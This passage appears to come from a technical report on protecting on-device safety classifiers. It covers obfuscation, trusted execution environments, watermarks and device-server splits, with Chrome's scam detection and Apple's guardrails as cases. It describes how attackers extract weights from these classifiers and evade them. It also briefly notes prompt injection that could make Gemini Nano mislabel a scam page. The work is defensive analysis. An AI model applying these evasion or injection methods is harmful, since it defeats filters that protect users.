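Several of the same researchers broke it a year later in *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The app needs the correct weights when it runs, a weakness that also undermines file encryption. By observing the running program, the researchers recovered an average of 98.76% of the weights across the ten models and told real layers from fake ones 99.89% of the time. Each model took 5 to 20 minutes.

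The replacement tool, DynaMO, never restores the original weights. It changes the weights in one layer and makes the opposite change in a later one. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2, so an input of 4 gives 24. DynaMO might store 1.5 and 4 instead. The intermediate result is 6 instead of 12, but the final answer is still 24. DynaMO picks the pairs of layers at random. The extra layers it adds now take part in the calculation, which makes them harder to recognize as fake.

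| | Original models | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the attack recovered | Not applicable | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Average memory per model | 58.4 MB | 72.8 MB | 74.8 MB |
| Average time for 1,000 inputs on a phone | 73.9 s | 74.3 s | 74.8 s |

DynaMO uses 28.1% more memory on average than the original models, but most of that comes from the older disguise it builds on. The increase varies widely by model. Memory for a small fruit-recognition model almost doubled, from 13.5 MB to 26.9 MB, while the largest model needed only 11% more. The speed test used 20 added layers and the extraction test used up to 30, so the protection that produced the 52.52% result in the extraction test might be slightly slower than the table suggests.

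The 52.52% may also be optimistic, because the researchers measured it with an attack they had designed for the older disguise and didn't test one designed for DynaMO.

### Why a disguised model keeps its weaknesses

A disguised model has to compute the original function, because the provider's users need the right answers and the software can't distinguish them from attackers. In the DynaMO tests, the disguised models' outputs differed from the originals' by about one part in seven million. A prohibited photo altered to score 0.79 on the original model, just under a threshold of 0.80, will therefore also score 0.79 on the disguised one.

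The extraction rate doesn't measure this, because it counts a weight as recovered only if the value is within 0.0001 of the original. In the tiny example, an attacker who read 1.5 and 4 would count as recovering neither weight, but the two numbers together still turn an input of 4 into 24. DynaMO may therefore prevent a rival from getting a clean copy of the model but leave the model no harder to fool.

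Huang and colleagues describe a basic limit of obfuscation in their survey. However the provider hides the model's structure and weights, they have to combine into the original function when the app uses the model, and an attacker who controls the phone can study the program at that point. The survey also describes CustomDLCoder, which replaces the model file with generated program code. An attacker who scans apps for model files would find nothing, but the code still has to do the same calculation.

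Obfuscation is still worth considering because it takes little effort to apply. It slows down anyone who wants to collect models in bulk, and it adds work to the first attack on a particular model. A provider could also randomize the obfuscation again with each update, so attackers would have to repeat some of that work. Images that fooled the previous version would still fool the new one unless the provider had also retrained the model.

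### Running the whole model in isolated hardware

Arm TrustZone, a trusted execution environment (TEE) found in many phones, divides the system into a normal side, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure side, which runs a few trusted programs. Even an owner with full control of the operating system should not be able to read the secure side's memory. If the whole classifier runs on the secure side, readable weights never appear in ordinary memory, where attackers found them in encrypted and obfuscated apps.

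Speed has been the main obstacle to running a whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at up to 50 times, and *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports 112 times for language models. The TEE normally has little memory and can't use the phone's AI chip.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. A model always uses its layers in the same order, so the system loads and decrypts the next layers while it is still computing the earlier ones. It allocates secure memory when the model starts and releases it afterwards. To share the AI chip, the system keeps most of the chip's control software on the normal side and runs a program of about 1,000 lines on the secure side. That program checks each protected job and locks the normal side out of the chip while the job runs.

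In tests on four language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token (a word or part of a word) than an unprotected model that also had to load from storage. After that, it produced tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

Measurements from the test device, a small computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, let us convert these percentages into seconds. Its ordinary processor cores took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with the largest model. Its AI chip was 12.5 times as fast, which would reduce the time to about 13.1 seconds.

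| Setup | Estimated wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| Unprotected, with the AI chip | 13.1 s |
| TZ-LLM, 5.2% longer | 13.8 s |
| TZ-LLM, 28.3% longer | 16.8 s |
| Simple TEE version, without the AI chip | About 176 s |

The protection therefore adds 0.7 to 3.7 seconds to the wait for the first token. The measured overhead for prompts of exactly this length was 10.2% to 15.2%, so 1.3 to 2 seconds is the better estimate. If the rest of the answer took 20 seconds without protection, it would take 0.3 to 1 second longer with it. That extra delay would barely affect a guardrail that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", because producing the first token takes nearly all of its time.

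A guardrail may do worse than these figures suggest, because it has to be ready whenever a message or photo arrives. Wang and colleagues report an overhead of up to 8.5 times compared with a model that is already in memory, with the worst results on short prompts. A provider could avoid much of this overhead by keeping the classifier in secure memory permanently. That would be wasteful for an 8 GB language model on a phone, but reasonable for a photo classifier of a few megabytes.

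Not every provider can use this protection. TZ-LLM needed changes to the software on the secure side, which a phone manufacturer can make but an ordinary app developer usually can't. Huang and colleagues say that phones still lack a widely adopted way for developers to run AI models in a TEE without specialized work. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that newer designs from Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA can protect larger workloads but have limited availability.

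### Physical access to the hardware

These protections depend on the hardware keeping out the device's owner, who is the person best placed to open it. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who can read the memory chips directly might find the model's weights. A cold-boot attack, for example, recovers data that remains in memory after a restart or loss of power. Wang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model and expect future hardware with encrypted memory to deal with them.

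They also accept that the normal side can see the sizes of the model's parts and how long protected jobs take, which could reveal the model's structure but not its weights. Their experiments measured speed. For security, they explain how the system blocks each attack route but report no attempts to extract the weights.

GuardiaNN, a design in Huang and colleagues' survey, keeps the model encrypted in the phone's main memory and decrypts it only on the secure side. Someone reading the memory chips should then find less, but the phone's owner would still have unlimited time to look for another weakness.

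Evidence about one processor doesn't carry over to another. TZ-LLM's results come from the RK3588, while researchers tested some other TEE protections on Intel's SGX, a different technology for PCs and servers. A reviewer should ask which processor the provider's phones use and whether anyone has physically attacked it. A provider that relies on a TEE to protect the model from the phone's owner can't exclude physical attacks from its threat model just because the researchers did.

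### Keeping only selected parts inside

A provider could save time by putting only the sensitive parts of a model in the TEE, but it has to know which parts those are. Zhang, Gong and their co-authors tested five designs that chose those parts differently. One protected the last layer, another the first four layers, and a third the largest 1% of the weights.

The researchers assumed an attacker who had a public model of the same general type and could query the protected model a limited number of times, using less than 1% as many examples as that model was trained on. They measured how accurately the attacker could copy the model, and compared this with the result when the whole model was inside the TEE.

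| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to whole-model protection |
|---|---|
| Whole model inside | 1.00 |
| Selected parts inside, five designs | 3.76 to 3.92 |
| None | 4.24 |

The five designs removed only about 10% to 15% of the advantage an attacker gets from an unprotected model. They also did little to stop an attacker from working out whether a particular item was in the training data, which matters if the provider trained the guardrail on illegal or private images.

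Zhang and colleagues blame the problem on providers dividing the model only after training it, when private information has already spread through all the layers. They also found that the best dividing line varied with the model and the data, so a provider can't copy a setting that worked for somebody else.

Their own design, TEESlice, reverses the order. It starts with a public model, adds small private pieces, and trains only those pieces on the private data. The public part can then run outside the TEE without revealing anything private. In their tests, TEESlice protected the model as well as running all of it inside the TEE, with about a tenth of the computation and no loss of accuracy. However, the provider has to rebuild and retrain its model to use TEESlice. The public base also remains exposed, and knowing it already helps an evader.

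*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides a finished model more finely. It scores each block of weights by how much the block affects the model's decisions and how far those decisions have moved from the public model's. It then simulates a theft and adds blocks to the protected set until the stolen copy's advantage over one made with the whole model hidden falls within a small limit, typically one percentage point.

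On four models and two kinds of hardware, TensorShield gave almost the same protection as shielding every layer and ran 5.85 times as fast on average, and up to 25.35 times as fast. Huang and colleagues report that measuring the hardware alone took 23 to 85 minutes, but the provider does this preparation before release.

Sun, Jiang and their co-authors choose which blocks to protect by simulating one kind of model theft and measuring how well it works with a limited number of queries. This is the weak point of their method, because a different attack might require protecting different blocks. They also exclude side channels, such as timing and power use, from their threat model.

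### Doing disguised calculations outside

A third design keeps the secrets inside the TEE but sends the heavy arithmetic to the phone's graphics processor in disguised form. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a table of inputs, X, by a table of weights, W. The TEE could add a table of random numbers, R, to the weights and give the graphics processor only the sum. It would then remove the effect of R from the answer:

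X(W + R) − XR = XW.

If R is completely random, the disguise is very strong, but the TEE has to calculate XR itself, which takes as much computation as the multiplication it was meant to avoid. Practical schemes therefore use disguises that are quick to undo, and these leave patterns in the weights.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker can exploit such a pattern. Many schemes shuffle the columns of the weight table and multiply each column by a secret number. If you think of a column as an arrow, shuffling moves it and multiplying changes its length, but its direction stays the same. For example, the column (3, 4) might become (6, 8), which points the same way. When a provider has adapted a public model, most of the arrows still point in nearly the same directions as in the public version, so an attacker can match them up.

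The ArrowMatch attack worked on all five protection schemes tested. The stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made with black-box access, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection.

The same study proposed a defense, ArrowCloak, which also changes the vectors' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. The ArrowMatch attack did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than an attack with black-box access. On a machine with Intel's SGX, a system using ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times as fast as one with the whole model inside the TEE.

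In August 2026, about a year after ArrowCloak appeared, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) reported an attack that broke it by matching 99.92% to 100% of the disguised columns to the originals. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the protected ones on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack used no queries, so limiting the TEE's responses would not have stopped it.

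ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that breaking it would mean solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues object that the argument runs in the wrong direction. To show that a scheme is as hard to break as a known problem is to solve, its designers have to prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem. Rewriting the scheme to look like the problem doesn't prove this, because the scheme may be an unusually easy case of the problem. A reviewer who sees such a claim should ask a cryptographer to check the direction of the proof.

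Liu and colleagues also tried strengthening the disguise with more secret arrows. With 512 arrows, the rebuilt model gave the same answer as the original only 48.05% of the time on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. However, the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns, and the stronger disguise increased the TEE's workload.

In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues found a weakness shared by a family of obfuscation schemes. They tested five schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, on ten combinations of model and task. The stolen copies had an average accuracy of 90.3% to 90.6%, depending on the scheme, compared with 91.1% when the model had no protection and 62.5% when the attacker had only black-box access.

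Huang and colleagues report that one of the five, NNSplitter, reduced the accuracy of the exposed part of a model to 10% by hiding just 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware. The exposed part is therefore useless as it stands, but this result doesn't measure how hard the missing weights are to replace. The September attack rebuilt models with this protection to an average accuracy of 90.5%.

Zhou, Li and their co-authors propose a stronger disguise that takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak. It reduced the stolen copies' accuracy to 62.2%, about what an attacker gets with only black-box access. But they tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to the new disguise, and ArrowCloak had also done well against the attack it was designed to resist. They state that they don't claim the new disguise is secure in general.

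*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes earlier schemes as either secure and slow or fast and insecure. A reviewer should assume that a fast disguise only delays an attacker unless independent researchers have tried to break that exact version. All of these attacks start from a public model that the provider has adapted, so they don't show how well the schemes would protect a model trained privately from the start. This could be a reason for a large company to train its own model privately.

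### What the owner can do without seeing the weights

Even a perfect TEE only reduces an attacker's white-box access to black-box access. Wang and colleagues, who developed ArrowCloak, treat limiting attackers to black-box access as the best protection they can hope for, and argue that an attacker could query the model even if the provider kept it on a server.

That argument works less well for a guardrail on the owner's phone, because the provider can monitor queries to its server but not queries on the phone. A TEE keeps the attacker from computing the model's gradients, but it doesn't give the provider a log of those queries.

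The studies mostly avoid this problem by limiting the attacker's queries to 1% of the size of the training data. Nothing on the phone enforces such a limit. If the provider trained its classifier on a million images, the limit would be 10,000 queries. The phone's owner could make 720,000 in ten hours at a twentieth of a second per image. Zhang, Gong and their co-authors call black-box theft expensive because it usually takes tens of thousands of queries, but 50,000 would take this owner about 42 minutes.

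Someone trying to evade the classifier may need far fewer queries. Debenedetti and colleagues typically needed 225 per image against a commercial nudity detector, which would take about 11 seconds at the same speed. A provider can hide the score and return only a verdict, as all 24 apps that Zhang, Gong and their co-authors surveyed did. But the device's owner can always learn the verdict by seeing whether the photo is blurred.

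Hiding the weights still hinders an evader somewhat, because the attacker has to search by trial and error on a real phone instead of running thousands of copies in a data centre. The TEE could also limit how many images it scores per minute. For a photo filter, that limit can't be very strict, because someone scrolling through an album needs hundreds of verdicts in a short time. An attacker can also get around the limit by buying more phones.

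A TEE that protects only the model also leaves the verdict open to tampering once it reaches ordinary software.

### Watermarks and proof of copying

A watermark lets a provider recognize its model after somebody has copied it. The provider slightly changes the model so that it gives a chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a photo. If a rival's app later gives the same odd answers to the same triggers, the provider has evidence that the app contains its model. The provider can test for this by using the app normally, without access to the weights.

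*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets an app store watermark the models in finished apps for developers who lack the expertise. The tool added watermarks to 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%), but this figure doesn't measure how many watermarks would survive a thief's attempts to remove them. To add a watermark, the tool had to extract the model, alter it and put it back into a working app, so an outsider could do all three with those 327 apps.

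In tests on three common image models, the watermark responded correctly more than 80% of the time, but it made the models less accurate on ordinary images. In their survey, Huang and colleagues report a loss of up to 12.76% when the tool has no information about the model's labels, which would be far too much for most guardrails. They also warn that a thief might disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format or having the app change the model's inputs and outputs.

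Watermarking a guardrail takes extra care because a trigger-based watermark is a deliberate error. If the trigger made the classifier pass a prohibited photo, anyone who discovered it could get past the filter. The provider should choose a trigger that causes only harmless errors, and should keep it as secret as any other unfixed weakness.

Proof of copying doesn't prevent evasion. A rival has to put the stolen model in a product, where the provider can find and test it, but an attacker who wants to evade the filter can keep the copy on a private computer and send out only the altered photos, which carry no watermark. Even if the provider discovered the copy and won in court, every photo the attacker had prepared would still get past the filter until the provider changed the model.

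### Matching protections to the four attackers

Protections that hide the weights barely affect an owner trying to escape the filter. They affect outside evaders and false-flaggers more, and copiers most. The table also includes attestation, the app-binding tool MMGuard and adversarial training, because a provider will choose among all of them.

| Protection | Owner escaping the filter | Outside evader | False-flagger | Copier |
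|---|---|---|---|---|
| File encryption | No effect | Short delay | Short delay | Stops bulk collection, delays a determined copier |
| Obfuscation | No effect | Delay, but the model makes the same mistakes | Delay, but the model makes the same mistakes | Makes a clean copy harder to get |
| Whole model in a TEE | Little effect if the blur happens outside it | Removes gradients, leaves unlimited private queries | Removes gradients, leaves unlimited private queries | Strong, if the hardware resists the owner |
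| Selected parts in a TEE | Little effect | At best the same as the whole model inside | At best the same as the whole model inside | Weak in five older designs, promising in TEESlice and TensorShield |
| Disguised calculations outside a TEE | Little effect | Delay at most for the schemes broken in 2026 | Delay at most for the schemes broken in 2026 | Weak for models adapted from public ones |
| Watermark | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps prove copying afterwards |
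| Attestation | Useful if a server can refuse the device | Little effect, since the evader can use a genuine phone | Little effect, for the same reason | Little effect |
| MMGuard | Stops simple model swaps, unless the filter stops working when the check fails | Little effect | Little effect | Makes the stored copy useless until the copier recovers the key or the weights |
| Adversarial training | No effect on switching the filter off | Fewer altered items get through | May reduce forced false alarms, but needs its own test | No effect |

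## Dividing the work between device and server, and keeping it current

Encryption, obfuscation and secure hardware are meant to protect a classifier that is already on the attacker's device. A provider can instead make part of the decision on its own servers, where the attacker can't study it, and frequently replace the classifier on the device. The server usually needs some of the user's content, so dividing the work affects privacy as well as security.

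### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the provider learns about the user | What an attacker can study privately | With no connection | In an end-to-end encrypted chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device only | Nothing, unless the user reports something | The whole classifier | Works normally | Works normally |
| Server only | All the content it checks | Nothing, because every test is a query that the provider can log | No check | The server can't read the messages |
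| Device first, with server confirmation | The items the device flags, or a summary of them | The device's part, including what it ignores | The device must act alone or not at all | Works only if the device sends something out of the chat |
| Independent checks on both | All the content the server checks | The device's classifier | The device's check still works | Only the device's check works |

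Web pages and messages need a connection to arrive, so losing it matters less for them than for a camera or photos already on the phone. A fallback can partly make up for the lost connection. According to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, Chrome normally checks unfamiliar addresses with Google's servers, but if a request fails, it can use an on-device list of unsafe sites.

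Server confirmation and independent checks both use two classifiers, but server confirmation leads to action only if both flag an item, while independent checks require a flag from only one. Suppose each classifier catches 90% of prohibited items, wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the other.

| | Both must flag the item | Either can flag the item |
|---|---|---|
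| Innocent items flagged | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Prohibited items caught | 81% | 99% |
| Caught after an attack cuts the device's rate to 10% | 9% | 91% |
| Caught if the attack also cuts the server's rate to 60% | 6% | 64% |

Server confirmation removes nearly all the false alarms, but the server never examines items that the device let through, so an attacker who fools the device evades the whole system. The secret second hash in Apple's NeuralHash plan had the same limit. It could reject images altered to force a match, but it could not find images altered to avoid one. A server that checks every item independently withstands this attack much better, but this raises more false alarms and requires the provider to see everything.

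### How Chrome divided the work in 2025

Chrome's scam detection used a form of server confirmation. Bawa and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. A page did something typical of tech support scams, such as asking to take over the keyboard. This triggered the check.
2. Chrome gave the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model stored on the computer, and asked it for security signals. In the first version, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025), these were the brand name and a summary of the page's intent.
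3. Chrome sent the signals to Google's Safe Browsing servers, which combined them with other information about the site.
4. If the servers judged the page likely to be a scam, Chrome showed a warning.

Suppose Gemini Nano detected Microsoft's name on a page, along with a prompt to phone a support line. Microsoft's real support pages might fit that description too. But if the server had data showing that the site's address was two days old and unconnected to Microsoft, there would be good grounds for a warning.

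This design removed several weaknesses of a device-only classifier. A scammer could run Gemini Nano privately but had to contact Google to learn the final verdict, which gave Google a chance to notice the testing. Rewording a page didn't change the site's reputation. Google could also change how it reached verdicts without sending anything to users' computers.

The scammer could still attack the steps that ran on the computer. A page that didn't set off a trigger never reached the model. Bawa and colleagues said they were also still working on prompt injection, in which a language model treats text on a page as instructions, and timing bypass, which presumably means hiding the scam while the model is checking.

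Prompt injection matters here because the server depended on the model's summary. If injected text made Gemini Nano describe a fake virus warning as a recipe site, Safe Browsing would receive a harmless description and might have no other grounds for a warning. Google could crawl the page itself, but some scam sites show crawlers a different page.

People who hadn't opted in to Enhanced Protection benefited only indirectly, after Google added a newly discovered site to its blocklist.

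### Google's change of direction in 2026

In January, Google was still extending the split design. Its *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe an Android version in which the phone looks for visual signs of a scam and requests the final verdict from Safe Browsing.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* that on October 20, Google moved Chrome's Gemini model from the device to its servers for Enhanced Protection users. Gemini Nano had run on the device for about 17 months, and a threat model based on Google's 2025 description is now out of date. The server model also checks for fake antivirus and browser-update scams, and Safe Browsing still combines the model's analysis with other evidence.

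Running the page-reading model on a server stops scammers from copying it and lets Google use a more powerful one. But the new model still reads text written by scammers, so prompt injection remains possible. Google says that Chrome sends page text to the server only when a site shows "high-confidence scam indicators". If Chrome looks for these on the device, as seems likely, a scammer can still study that check and try to keep a page from reaching the server.

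The drawback is that page text now leaves the device. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, notes that this may worry users, although Google promises not to log or keep the text or train models on it. That promise also weakens security, because Google can't search old pages when it discovers a new kind of scam.

Gangwar recalls that some users mistook the local model's large file for malware, and TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model* reported that Google was testing a switch to disable the model.

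Google also added a milder warning for suspicious sites, alongside the full-page red one for sites it is confident are dangerous. A false alarm does less harm when the warning is milder, so Google can warn people about pages it would previously have let through. In *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, Rijo (2026) points out that Google hasn't published the thresholds or explained how it will review mistakes.

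Six days earlier, Google had described the opposite choice for private chats. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) presents a project with Singapore's government technology agency that uses small Gemma models to spot scams without sending any chat data to the cloud. The two decisions are compatible because a scam page comes from a stranger, while a chat also contains the user's own words. However, the chat filter is easier to study because anyone can download Gemma. A scammer can therefore practise on the base model without extracting anything from a phone.

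### Apple's guardrails for other companies' apps

Apple lets developers build its on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters, into their own apps, and supplies guardrails with it. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, explains how the guardrails work. One check covers all input to the model, including the developer's instructions and the user's prompt. Another covers the output, so it may stop a harmful answer even when the input check has missed the prompt that led to it.

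When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error, and the developer decides what the user sees. Apple suggests that developers can ignore the error if the feature runs in the background, but should tell the user that the app can't handle the request if the user is waiting for a result. In Apple's own image generator, the user can undo the prompt that caused the problem.

Apple tells developers they remain responsible for their apps. It advises them to write safety instructions for the model, keep users' text out of those instructions, and add protections suited to the app, such as a list of banned words or their own classifier. Apple compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes would all have to line up for harmful content to get through. The comparison suits accidents better than attacks on a phone, because an attacker who owns the phone can look for a prompt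 that gets through every layer.

In Chrome, the attacker is usually a stranger and the user wants the warning. With Apple's model, the user may be the attacker, and there may be no server to detect repeated attempts. Sending every prompt to a server for confirmation would help, but it would reveal what people write and stop the feature from working offline.

In an overview of its models, Apple (2025) says it trains its guardrail models on language-specific data and has people look for weaknesses in each region. Apple gives no detection rate for the guardrails, so developers who need one have to measure it in their finished apps.

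### Updates and the 28 exposed days

Suppose a provider replaces its classifier every 30 days and an attacker needs 2 days to adapt to each new version. The attacker then has a working attack for 28 of the 30 days. More generally, the exposed share of the time is

(days between updates − days needed to adapt) / days between updates.

| Days between updates | Days needed to adapt | Exposed share |
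|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 93% |
| 24 | 2 | 92% |
| 7 | 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 30 | 10 | 67% |

The 24-day row is close to Chrome's release schedule. Google planned four releases between July 14 and September 23, 2026, 22 to 25 days apart. If the attacker adapts in 2 days, updating slightly more often barely helps. Making the model harder to attack, so that adapting takes 10 days, helps more than updating every week.

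The formula optimistically assumes that each update breaks the old attack. When Google retrained its phishing filter daily, the altered pages in one of the earlier studies still got through. If old attacks keep working, all 30 days are exposed.

It also assumes that everyone gets the update at once. Providers often release a new version in stages to catch crashes and false alarms before they affect everyone. Google released a search feature in Chrome to 1% of users in one version and to all users in the next. If a new classifier goes to 1% of users a week early, an attacker who gets one of those copies can have an attack ready five days before the main release. The other 99% of users would have no protected days, because the old attack works until they update and the new one works as soon as they do. A provider can shorten the early stage by doing more of its false-alarm testing beforehand.

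Providers can also release an update whenever they discover an attack. If this provider noticed each attack after 3 days and released a fix a day later, every version would have 2 protected days and 4 exposed ones. That would reduce the exposed days in a month from 28 to 20 but require five updates.

Some parts of an on-device classifier are easier to update than others. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) found that Chrome downloads its phishing models separately from the browser. The classification threshold was fixed at 0.5 until September 2020, when Google's servers began supplying it. The researchers then saw values from 0.2 to 0.9. A server can send a new threshold quickly, but the attacker also receives it.

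Different devices may also run different models. Google offers scam detection for text messages in more than 20 countries but uses its more capable Gemini model only on the latest flagship phones in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. If 20% of phones had a model that caught 90% of scams and the rest had one that caught 60%, the overall rate would be 66%, assuming scammers targeted all phones equally. A provider that quoted only the 90% figure would overstate its overall detection rate.

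New versions create work for developers as well. Apple says anyone who has trained an adapter, an add-on that teaches its model a new skill, must retrain it for each new model version. Developers also need to repeat their safety tests, since the new version may respond differently to a prompt that the old one refused.

### Three years of Chrome's phishing protection

Pourmohamad and colleagues provide rare evidence of how well a split design worked over time. They followed Chrome from 2019 to 2023, before Google introduced Gemini Nano. Chrome then scored pages on the device and reported suspicious ones to Google, which could add them to the blocklist that protects other users.

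In May 2020, the researchers visited 300 known phishing sites. Chrome's classifier ran on 66% of them and caught 14% of those, or about 9% of the total. That figure may be too high, since the classifier missed 96% of sites in a separate test of 100, which the researchers also date to May 2020. They didn't measure false alarms.

The classifier never ran on the other 34%, so a perfect model would have missed them too. In 44% of these cases, Chrome had failed to load the model or the part that calculates the score. In another 11%, it couldn't extract the page's features. Chrome stops trying after half a second so that it doesn't slow down the browser, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit this limit.

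To measure the effect on other users, the researchers created harmless imitation phishing sites on new addresses and recorded when Google blocklisted them. In 2020, Google blocklisted only 1 of the 175 sites that nobody had reported. In April 2023, they repeated the test with 245 unreported sites.

| Type of site | Standard Protection | Enhanced Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary login page | 34 of 70 | 23 of 35 |
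| Login page hidden from security crawlers | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Page with no login form at first | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

These totals cover seven days. In the study, Google blocklisted none of the ordinary login pages in the first 30 minutes, 10% within an hour and 51% within a week. The median time to blocklist sites that Chrome had detected was 110 minutes. That is far too slow if the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, as Google said in 2025.

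The blocklist figures show that server confirmation can be the slowest step, and that it gave little protection against scams designed to avoid it. They don't measure how often Chrome warned the first visitor, who could get a local warning before Google confirmed anything. A provider that uses a split design should report how soon it warns the first user and how soon it warns everyone else.

### Learning of failures without collecting private content

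Even with a device-only classifier, a provider can get some evidence of failures without collecting everyone's content.

User reports can be very effective. In the 2020 experiment, researchers reported 315 sites, and Google blocklisted 310 of them in desktop Chrome but only 165 on phones. Apple collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on generated images, and developers can report safety problems directly. But people report only what they notice, and a victim may not recognize a scam until the money is gone. Someone who has deliberately bypassed a filter won't tell the provider.

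Users who opt in to sharing samples give the provider real examples. More than a billion people had turned on Enhanced Protection by 2025, according to Rijo, and Google's *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* says that the company anonymizes their data whenever possible. However, people who opt in may not be typical, and attackers can stay out or submit misleading samples. Nudity filters would benefit most from samples that a provider should be least willing to collect.

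Aggregate counts, such as the number of warnings per thousand devices, reveal less about each person. A phone can also add noise to its answer. Suppose each phone reports whether its filter acted that week but gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the true share is p, the share of phones answering "yes" will be

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

If 26% answer "yes", the true share is about 2%, but no single answer proves anything about the phone's owner. The margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points with a million phones and more than 5 points with a thousand, which is too large to measure a 2% share. Repeated answers from the same phone would gradually reveal the truth about it.

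Warning counts don't show what the filter missed. If warnings fall by half, there may be fewer scams, fewer false alarms or a successful new attack. An increase would be just as ambiguous. Pogorelec reports Google's claim that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer than Standard Protection. The claim is based on the average number of warnings each group saw, which doesn't show how many warnings were correct or how many scams got through.

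A provider can partly fill this gap with its own test items, much as Pourmohamad and colleagues did with their imitation sites. Testing the filter on the same items across every supported phone and model version would reveal which ones it misses, without using anyone's private content. The provider needs to add new items from user reports regularly, or the test will measure only how well the filter handles old attacks.

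### Choosing an arrangement

1. Start with the harm from a mistake. If a false alarm could close an account or lead to a police report, don't let the device's verdict decide alone. Require separate evidence and a human reviewer. If a single missed item could cause severe harm, don't make the server's check depend on the device flagging the item first.
2. Decide what the provider may see. If the content must stay private, rule out any design that sends it to a server. Treat summaries as content too, because a sentence about a photo or message can be as revealing as the original.
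3. Identify the likely attacker. Server confirmation can work against outsiders, who can't stop the victim's device from contacting the server. It does little against owners, who can keep their own devices from sending anything. To resist an owner, the server needs its own copy of the content or a service it can refuse to provide.
4. Choose what happens when the server doesn't answer. Blocking everything may be reasonable for a rare, dangerous action, but not for a family's photo album.
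5. Estimate the exposed days using measured times for adapting an attack, noticing it and installing a fix. Then decide who will watch for failures and what evidence they will have.
6. If no arrangement meets these requirements, choose a milder action, promise less or don't release the filter.

| Filter | Harm from mistakes | Privacy need | Likely attacker | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
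| Warnings about scam websites | Lost money if it misses a scam, a dismissible warning if it is wrong | Moderate | Scammer | Device first with server confirmation, plus server checks on a sample of other pages from users who agree |
| Reports of abuse images in cloud storage that the provider can read | Severe in both directions | High, but the server already holds the files | Adult account holder | Server only, with human review before a report |
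| Blurring nude images in a child's encrypted chat | Possibly severe if it misses an image, mild if it blurs the wrong one | Very high | Outside offender, sometimes with the child's forced cooperation | Device only, with an easy way for the child to report |
| Guardrail for an offline writing app | Usually mild | High | The app's user | Device only, with limits on what the app can do |

The encrypted chat is the hardest case because the harm justifies a second check, but the privacy requirement rules it out. The provider can make the local model more robust and reporting easier, but it should also plan for images the filter will miss.
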